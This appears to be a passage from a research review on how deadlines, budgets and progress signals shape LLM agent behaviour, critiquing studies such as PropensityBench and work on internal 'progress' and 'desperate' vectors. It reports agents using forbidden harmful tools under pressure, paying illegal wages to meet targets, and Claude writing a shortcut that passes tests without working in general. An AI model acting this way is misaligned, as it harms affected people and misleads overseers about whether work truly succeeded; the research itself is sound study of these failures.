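The paper suggests that the generous models may value cooperation for its own sake. They might instead cooperate out of habit and pay little attention to the round number. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gives some support to this simpler explanation. It compared games with a stated final round to games with only a stated chance of continuing. A 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 more units of the game's currency when the end was uncertain. But when the prompt made clear that it was the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount in nearly every setting. It responded to whether the game was described as finite or open-ended, but it didn't seem to reason backwards from the last round. Smaller models responded the same way to both descriptions.

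Models may not cooperate less in the final rounds if they don't know when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prompt showed the current round number but not that the game would stop after round 15, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% throughout. An earlier version of the paper compared this result with the prediction for a known last round. The researchers corrected the comparison because the models couldn't have known which round was last. They ran no matching test with the end stated, so we can't tell how much knowing it would have changed these models' behavior.

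*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes a more gradual change. Its agents choose how much to produce in a shared market, where each can profit at the other's expense by producing more. One agent produced 4.5 units in the second-to-last round and 5.25 in the last, exactly the amount that maximised its own profit. The paper concludes that the agent's concern for the other declines continuously as the end approaches, but two rounds are little evidence for a continuous decline.

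An experimenter could test whether an agent's goal ends with the match by telling it before the last round that its next partner will see what it does. An agent that aims for points in later matches would then have a reason to cooperate, while one that aims for points only in this match would not. As in the machine example, the experimenter would have to ask for points in the prompt without saying which matches count.

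### Deadlines and forbidden shortcuts

An agent under time pressure might also break a rule to finish its task. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving agents a task and two tools for completing it, one of which was safe. The instructions clearly forbade using the other and described the harm it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, which the harness attributed to a system fault, so only the forbidden tool could finish the task.

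As long as the agent didn't use the forbidden tool, it kept receiving messages of increasing pressure, up to a maximum of 12. Each run applied one of six kinds of pressure, including time, money and threats to replace the agent. In the time condition, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour away. Nothing enforced the deadline, since the run ended only when the agent used the forbidden tool or had gone through all the messages.

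Without pressure messages, OpenAI's o3 used the forbidden tool in about 2.2% of scenarios, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B used it in 57.8%. With pressure messages, the average across all the models was 46.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0%. The rates under pressure combine all six kinds of pressure, so they aren't rates for deadlines alone. Sehwag and colleagues report that each kind increased the use of forbidden tools, by amounts that varied between models, so time pressure had some effect of its own.

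Even the time condition contained more than a deadline. As the deadline got closer, the messages also described greater losses from delay, offered more resources and announced more frequent monitoring. The senders became more senior, from automated systems to top executives. An agent that gave in might have been responding to any of these changes.

Agents also have more chances to fail under pressure than in the baseline without it. The baseline covers up to 12 turns, while a full run under pressure can last 156, and using the forbidden tool once at any point counts as a failure. An agent with a constant 2.2% chance of using it at each of the 13 stages (the baseline and the 12 messages) would do so in about 25% of full runs, even if the messages had no effect. Sehwag and colleagues found that many agents gave in immediately after the pressure began, which suggests that the extra chances don't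 fully explain the failures. Twelve neutral messages asking the agent to continue would have made a better baseline.

A deadline can also encourage rule-breaking by making it impossible to finish the task within the rules. In one example from *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026), an agent has to plan a trip that arrives in Tokyo by 09:00 without air travel. Repeated tool results show that no permitted route arrives in time, and the agent eventually decides that the rule is negotiable. Violations fell when the researchers kept both the urgent messages and the failed attempts away from the part of the system that made the plan. Because they removed both together, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from removing the urgent messages.

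Agents also break rules to meet targets when there is no deadline. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) describes agents that set wages while a cost target became stricter every ten periods. In the last phase, the target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five models paid the illegal wage and three kept to the minimum. In a matched version where the target never fell below the minimum, every model obeyed the law. This comparison is cleaner than the one in *PropensityBench* because its two versions differed only in the target. The result suggests a deadline may matter mostly when it rules out every permitted way to succeed.

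An experimenter could test this by giving agents a safe tool that takes ten minutes and a forbidden one that works instantly. The deadline could be five minutes away, twenty minutes away or absent, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If agents used the forbidden tool only with five minutes left, they would be breaking the rule to avoid failing the task. If they also used it with twenty minutes left, urgency itself would be affecting their choice.

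Neither result would show that an agent's goal stops at the deadline. The forbidden tools in *PropensityBench* come with warnings of serious harm, some of which would presumably happen later, but an agent that uses one may care more about the task than about the harm. The experimenter would also need to vary when the harm occurs. An agent with an internal deadline should be much more willing to use the forbidden tool if the harm comes a minute after the deadline than a minute before it.

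## What agents know about their remaining work

An agent with 20,000 tokens left should continue if the rest of its task will take 5,000, but should start writing up what it has if the rest will take 50,000. A countdown shows only the budget left, so the agent has to estimate the remaining work itself. If its estimate is poor, it will overrun or stop too soon, even if it tries to keep to its budget.

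Some researchers have asked agents partway through a task to estimate how much work remains. Others have looked for this estimate in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes each token.

### Asking an agent how much it still needs

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent attempt a task while the harness recorded each step and the tokens it used. They then replayed the recording to the same model one step at a time. After each step, the model saw the run so far, the tokens used and the cap on the whole run. It had to give a range for the tokens it still needed, or answer "impossible". Because the questions came after the run, the tokens used for estimates didn't add to the total the model was predicting.

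The harness capped the recorded runs, although Lin and colleagues describe them as free of any budget constraint. The caps were 2,500 tokens for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 3,500 tokens for questions that require searching, and 160 steps for software fixes from SWE-bench. A run that went over its cap counted as a failure. The fourth task, a simulated warehouse with limits on spending, time and storage, has no natural success or failure. The researchers therefore paired its recorded runs with cash targets and limits that the runs would meet in half the cases.

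When a run succeeded, a range scored points only if it contained the true remaining cost, and a narrower range scored more:

*S* = 1 − (*high* − *low*) / *R*

where *R* is the number of tokens the agent went on to use, and *S* can't fall below zero. Suppose the agent went on to use 1,000 tokens.

| Estimate | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 950 to 1,050 | 0.9 | Contains 1,000 and is narrow |
| 800 to 1,200 | 0.6 | Contains 1,000 |
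| 400 to 1,600 | 0 | Contains 1,000 but is too wide |
| 600 to 900 | 0 | Misses 1,000 |
| "Impossible" | 0 | The run succeeded |

The formula gets stricter as a run goes on. With 300 tokens left, a range 400 tokens wide always scores 0. Under this formula, the average score can't exceed the hit rate, which is the share of ranges that contained the true token count. Some of the averages that Lin and colleagues publish do exceed it, so their scores must include something else as well. The hit rate is easier to interpret than the average score.

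### Optimistic estimates and late warnings

When the models' ranges missed, they were too low more often than too high. This was true of all 20 combinations of model and task, at every stage of the runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the least.

Weaker models were more optimistic, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Another possible explanation is that models guess the length of an ordinary run, which would be too low for weaker models because they often take longer. On SWE-bench, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 12 steps and Qwen3-235B averaged 63. Run lengths are probably skewed too, since an unexpected bug can double the length of a run but good luck rarely halves it. A model that always predicted the most common length would then guess too low more often than too high.

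The estimates were least useful on runs that eventually failed. After 60% of the budget was gone, the models still rated these runs as feasible more than 70% of the time. That figure fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

An agent that expects to finish within its budget has no reason to hurry or to write up partial results. If it has underestimated the task, it will keep working until the harness cuts it off, just as an agent that ignores its budget would. An overrun is therefore poor evidence that an agent disregards its limit, unless the experimenter also knows how much work the agent expected the task to take.

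Some of the failures had little to do with budgets. A search run fails if the answer is wrong, even if the agent had plenty of tokens left. Three of the five models never correctly labeled a failing search run impossible. But two of those three, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took only about two steps per question, so they had few chances to do so and may have treated a wrong answer as correct.

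Cognition reported a different mistake in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which underestimated how many tokens it had left. This error would make an agent stop early, whereas underestimating how many tokens it needs would make it stop late. An agent could make both errors, which would partly cancel out.

Seeing more of a run didn't reliably improve feasibility judgements. On a measure that gives "feasible" and "impossible" equal weight, Gemini's judgements on Sokoban scored 21.9 points higher over the whole run than at the first step, while Qwen's on SWE-bench scored 12.5 points lower.

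In the warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the models with a simple rule: each remaining step will use as much money or storage as the average step so far. If an agent had spent $30,000 in 3 of its 12 steps, the rule would predict another $90,000 of spending. The models usually predicted storage better than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule often predicted spending as well as the models or better.

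### Good workers and good estimators

The model that completed the most tasks often didn't make the best estimates. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed, then the hit rate.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search questions | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9%, 30.3% | 75.8%, 23.1% | 56.2%, 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8%, 22.3% | 71.1%, 36.5% | 51.6%, 45.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8%, 23.2% | 53.9%, 20.7% | 39.1%, 8.8% |
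| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8%, 44.3% | 68.0%, 21.4% | 35.2%, 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3%, 6.5% | 35.2%, 0.0% | 7.0%, 10.8% |

Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and estimate quality. They link this figure to the hit rate in one place and to feasibility judgements in another. The warehouse task has no success rate, which leaves only 15 pairs of model and task, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.7. The claim that completing tasks and estimating are largely separate abilities is therefore plausible but not well established. The best hit rate in the table is below one half.

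### Stopping when the agent predicts failure

A warning that comes late in a run can still save money. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run as soon as the model answered "impossible".

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped | Wrong "impossible" answers on successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 124 of 215 | 6.6% |
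| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 123 of 221 | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 101 of 183 | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 140 of 306 | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 62 of 169 | 2.2% |

The overall success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

These savings seem too large for models that nearly always call a failing run feasible until the end. They are this large partly because a single "impossible" stops the run. A model that gives that answer at random on one step in five has a 67% chance of giving it at least once in five steps. The savings also came mostly from the warehouse and SWE-bench, and were close to zero on the search questions. The savings include all the tokens after the first "impossible", without subtracting the tokens used to ask for an estimate at every step.

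In this scheme the harness acts on the estimate. Lin and colleagues didn't feed the estimates back to the agent, so their experiment can't show whether an agent with a better idea of its remaining work would pace itself better.

### Training better estimates

Lin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to estimate budgets on Sokoban. Training it to imitate worked examples raised the accuracy of its feasibility judgements from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and mainly needed to learn how to express it. The mix of runs could also have contributed to the result, because a model that always answers "impossible" is right about every run that fails. Some models trained only by reinforcement learning did learn to always answer "impossible", and others gave answers in invalid formats.

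Ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the true value 10.5% of the time. After imitation followed by reinforcement learning, they contained it 47% of the time, and the midpoint of a typical range was off by 28%.

The 47% figure depends on how wide the ranges are. When the training examples used ranges 1,000 tokens wide, more than 90% of the model's ranges contained the true value, but they were too wide to be much use. The score also depends on the task, and the same model reached 56.7% on search questions and 78.5% on warehouse spending. Models trained on one task and tested on another kept only 17% to 36% of their score, so they had learned how much of a budget a particular kind of task tends to use rather than a general skill at estimating.

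### Answer length before the first word

A language model may hold information about its remaining work that it doesn't report when asked. Researchers test for this by training a probe, which is a small model, to predict the remaining work from the language model's hidden states.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded the hidden states of four chat models after each had read a prompt but before it began to answer. They trained probes to predict the answer's length in tokens from these states. On new prompts, the predictions correlated strongly with the actual lengths. The correlation was weaker but still clearly positive when they trained a probe on one collection of prompts and tested it on another. The hidden states of base models, which have had no training as assistants, contained less information about answer length.

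Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, and most chat models did only slightly better. If larger models have the same gap between what they represent internally and what they report, the estimates in *BAGEN* could understate what its models represent.

But the probe may be detecting the type of answer requested rather than a plan. Anyone who has seen the prompt can predict that an essay will be longer than a date. Testing on a second collection of prompts doesn't rule out this explanation, since essays are long in both. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information the probe detects influences what the model writes.

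Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a more negative conclusion about reasoning in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*. They trained probes to predict the total length of a model's reasoning from its hidden states at the start. The predictions were unreliable on most of the 12 kinds of task tested, and the researchers write that these early states "hardly have reliable internal clock". Two tasks looked like exceptions. One was deciding whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The model goes through the list item by item, so a longer list means longer reasoning, and the probe could succeed just by detecting the length of the list.

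A third task removed this shortcut. The model had to decide whether a path connects two points in a network, and the length of its reasoning depended on the path, not the size of the network. The probe did poorly on this task. Xu and colleagues also found that a probe for the final answer on the digit task performed at chance until the model had almost finished counting.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the type of request predicts how long a chat answer will be much better than it predicts how long a hard problem will take.

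### A progress bar for reasoning

Predicting how far a model has got in its reasoning should be easier than predicting the reasoning's length before it starts. Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf (2025), in *Overclocking LLM Reasoning*, labelled every token in a model's reasoning with its relative position, so that token 300 of 1,200 gets 0.25. They used two DeepSeek reasoning models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For each model and each of two sets of maths problems, they collected five answers to each of 30 problems. They kept all the answers to a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data.

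They then looked for a single direction, θ, in the last layer's hidden states that predicts the label. The prediction is a sum of the numbers in the hidden state, weighted by θ. The prediction followed the true position fairly well, and a more complex probe did no better. A network that read the hidden states in order was more accurate, and the researchers turned its output into a progress bar. However, such a network can also count tokens.

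A problem for the whole approach is that progress can be guessed from token counts. If most answers run to about 1,200 tokens, anyone who knows that the model has written 300 can guess that it is 25% done without understanding the solution. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) tested how accurate such guesses can be. They divided each answer into ten equal parts and trained probes on three small models to identify which part the model was writing. The probes were right 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. On answers longer than 16,000 tokens, which the training data did not include, accuracy fell to between 13% and 25%.

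Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues then compared the probes with rules that used only the token count and typical answer lengths, or the previous progress report. For Qwen3-0.6B, the best of six probes was off by 19 percentage points on average, while the rules were off by 23 or 24. Three of the probes did worse than every rule. The hidden states may contain some information beyond position, but these probes could find little.

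Chance explains only a small part of the error in the model's estimates of its own progress. The researchers took partial solutions and had the model finish each one eight times. For Qwen3-4B, the progress implied by these completions at a given point varied by less than 3 percentage points on average. A version trained to report its own progress was still off by 16 points, so a better estimator could in principle be much more accurate.

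*ROM* (2026) uses stronger controls to study a narrower signal, which marks when a model's reasoning becomes redundant, for example because it has solved the problem and is only rechecking. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B's hidden states for the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after that moment in 61 answers to maths problems. Position alone couldn't predict whether tokens came before or after it, while the words alone gave 63.4% accuracy. The hidden states gave 84.6% accuracy even after the researchers removed whatever the words could explain. The signal is good enough for deciding when to stop, but it doesn't show how much work is left.

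### Changing the signal

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check this, Eisenstadt and colleagues changed the hidden state as the model wrote:

*h*<sub>new</sub> = *h* + αθ

With a positive α, the hidden state looks like one from later in the reasoning. In one example, the 32-billion-parameter model had to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table with three of them together. Without the intervention, it was still going back over its own arguments when it reached the 2,048-token limit. With α set to 100, it gave the correct answer of 720 after 806 tokens. The researchers report that the method also improved accuracy by cutting unnecessary reasoning.

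So the direction can affect how long the model reasons, but that doesn't show that the model uses an estimate of its progress. The researchers made the change in the last layer, close to the point where the model chooses its next word, and deliberately didn't alter the stored states that later steps read. Adding θ may simply make phrases typical of the end of a solution, such as "so the answer is", more likely. Once the model has written such a phrase, it will tend to finish.

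Other directions can also change reasoning length. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) built one from a long and a short version of the reasoning for a single example. Adding or subtracting it lengthened or shortened a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's reasoning on school maths problems. The method did not involve position or progress.

### The "desperate" vector in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers have also found an internal signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model whose early finishes Cognition called "context anxiety". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied how the model represents emotions. For each of 171 emotions, they had it write short stories about characters who feel that emotion, averaged the hidden states over those stories, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The resulting vector, a direction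 in the hidden states, becomes more active in text related to that emotion. The researchers stress that this doesn't mean the model feels anything.

In one transcript, deep in a coding session, the "desperate" vector rose when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens. This is suggestive, but a long coding session may also contain failed attempts and an impatient user, and we can't separate their effects from that of the token count with a single transcript. The vector also responds to the meaning of the text the model is reading or about to write, so it might rise whenever Claude writes about running low on tokens, whether or not the budget is low.

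The method the researchers used to check their vectors could settle this. They wrote prompts that differed in only one number, such as the dose of a painkiller that a user had taken. As the dose became dangerous, activation of the "afraid" vector rose and activation of the "calm" vector fell. A test of budgets would keep a coding transcript the same and change only the number of tokens remaining.

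The causal evidence comes from programming tasks that Claude couldn't complete honestly. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, describes one in which Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. Its correct solution was too slow. Claude then noticed that the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work in general. Activation of the "desperate" vector rose after each failure, peaked as Claude considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

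Sofroniew and colleagues then added the "desperate" vector to the model's hidden states at different strengths, a method called steering. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% across the range they tested. Steering with the "calm" vector reduced cheating. The "desperate" vector sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning remained composed, so a calm transcript doesn't show that the vector was inactive.

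In the steering experiment, the researchers changed the vector directly and did not vary the tasks or a budget. The time limit in the example applied to Claude's program, not to Claude's own work. The experiment supports the claim that the vector can increase cheating, but it did not test whether a low budget activates the vector, which remains possible. The agents that broke rules under time pressure in *PropensityBench* might have had a similar internal state, but that study measured only behaviour.

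The steering results that Anthropic summarises concern preferences, blackmail and cheating, so early finishing would need its own test. If steering Sonnet 4.5 towards "calm" near the end of its context window made it keep working, the vector would be a good candidate for a partial cause of context anxiety.

### Why a progress signal is not a goal

A system can track how much work remains without having a goal, as a download bar does. An agent with a goal needs information about its progress whether or not the goal includes a deadline. In the machine example, the agents with and without a deadline both need to know how many steps remain, so a probe could find that number in either one. An agent that stops out of habit might have a similar signal, because something has to trigger the habit.

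The "desperate" vector doesn't show what an agent's goal is either. An agent could become more willing to cut corners near a limit because it wants to finish the task by then, or because it wants the finished work to be useful for years afterwards.

An agent's internal estimate of its remaining steps could still be useful in an experiment if researchers could change it reliably. Suppose an agent has eight steps left and can give up 1 unit now to receive 5 units six steps later. If researchers lower its estimate from eight to four, the 5 units will seem to arrive after the limit. The agent should then refuse the trade only if its goal doesn't extend past the limit, but it might hurry its other work in either case.

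If an agent reads a countdown, changing the number in the prompt would be simpler than changing the agent's internal representation of it. Changing the internal representation would be useful if the agent had learned an unstated limit, since there would be no number to change. Eisenstadt and colleagues' direction probably wouldn't work for this, because it affects only the next word. Researchers would need a signal that the agent uses to compare plans.
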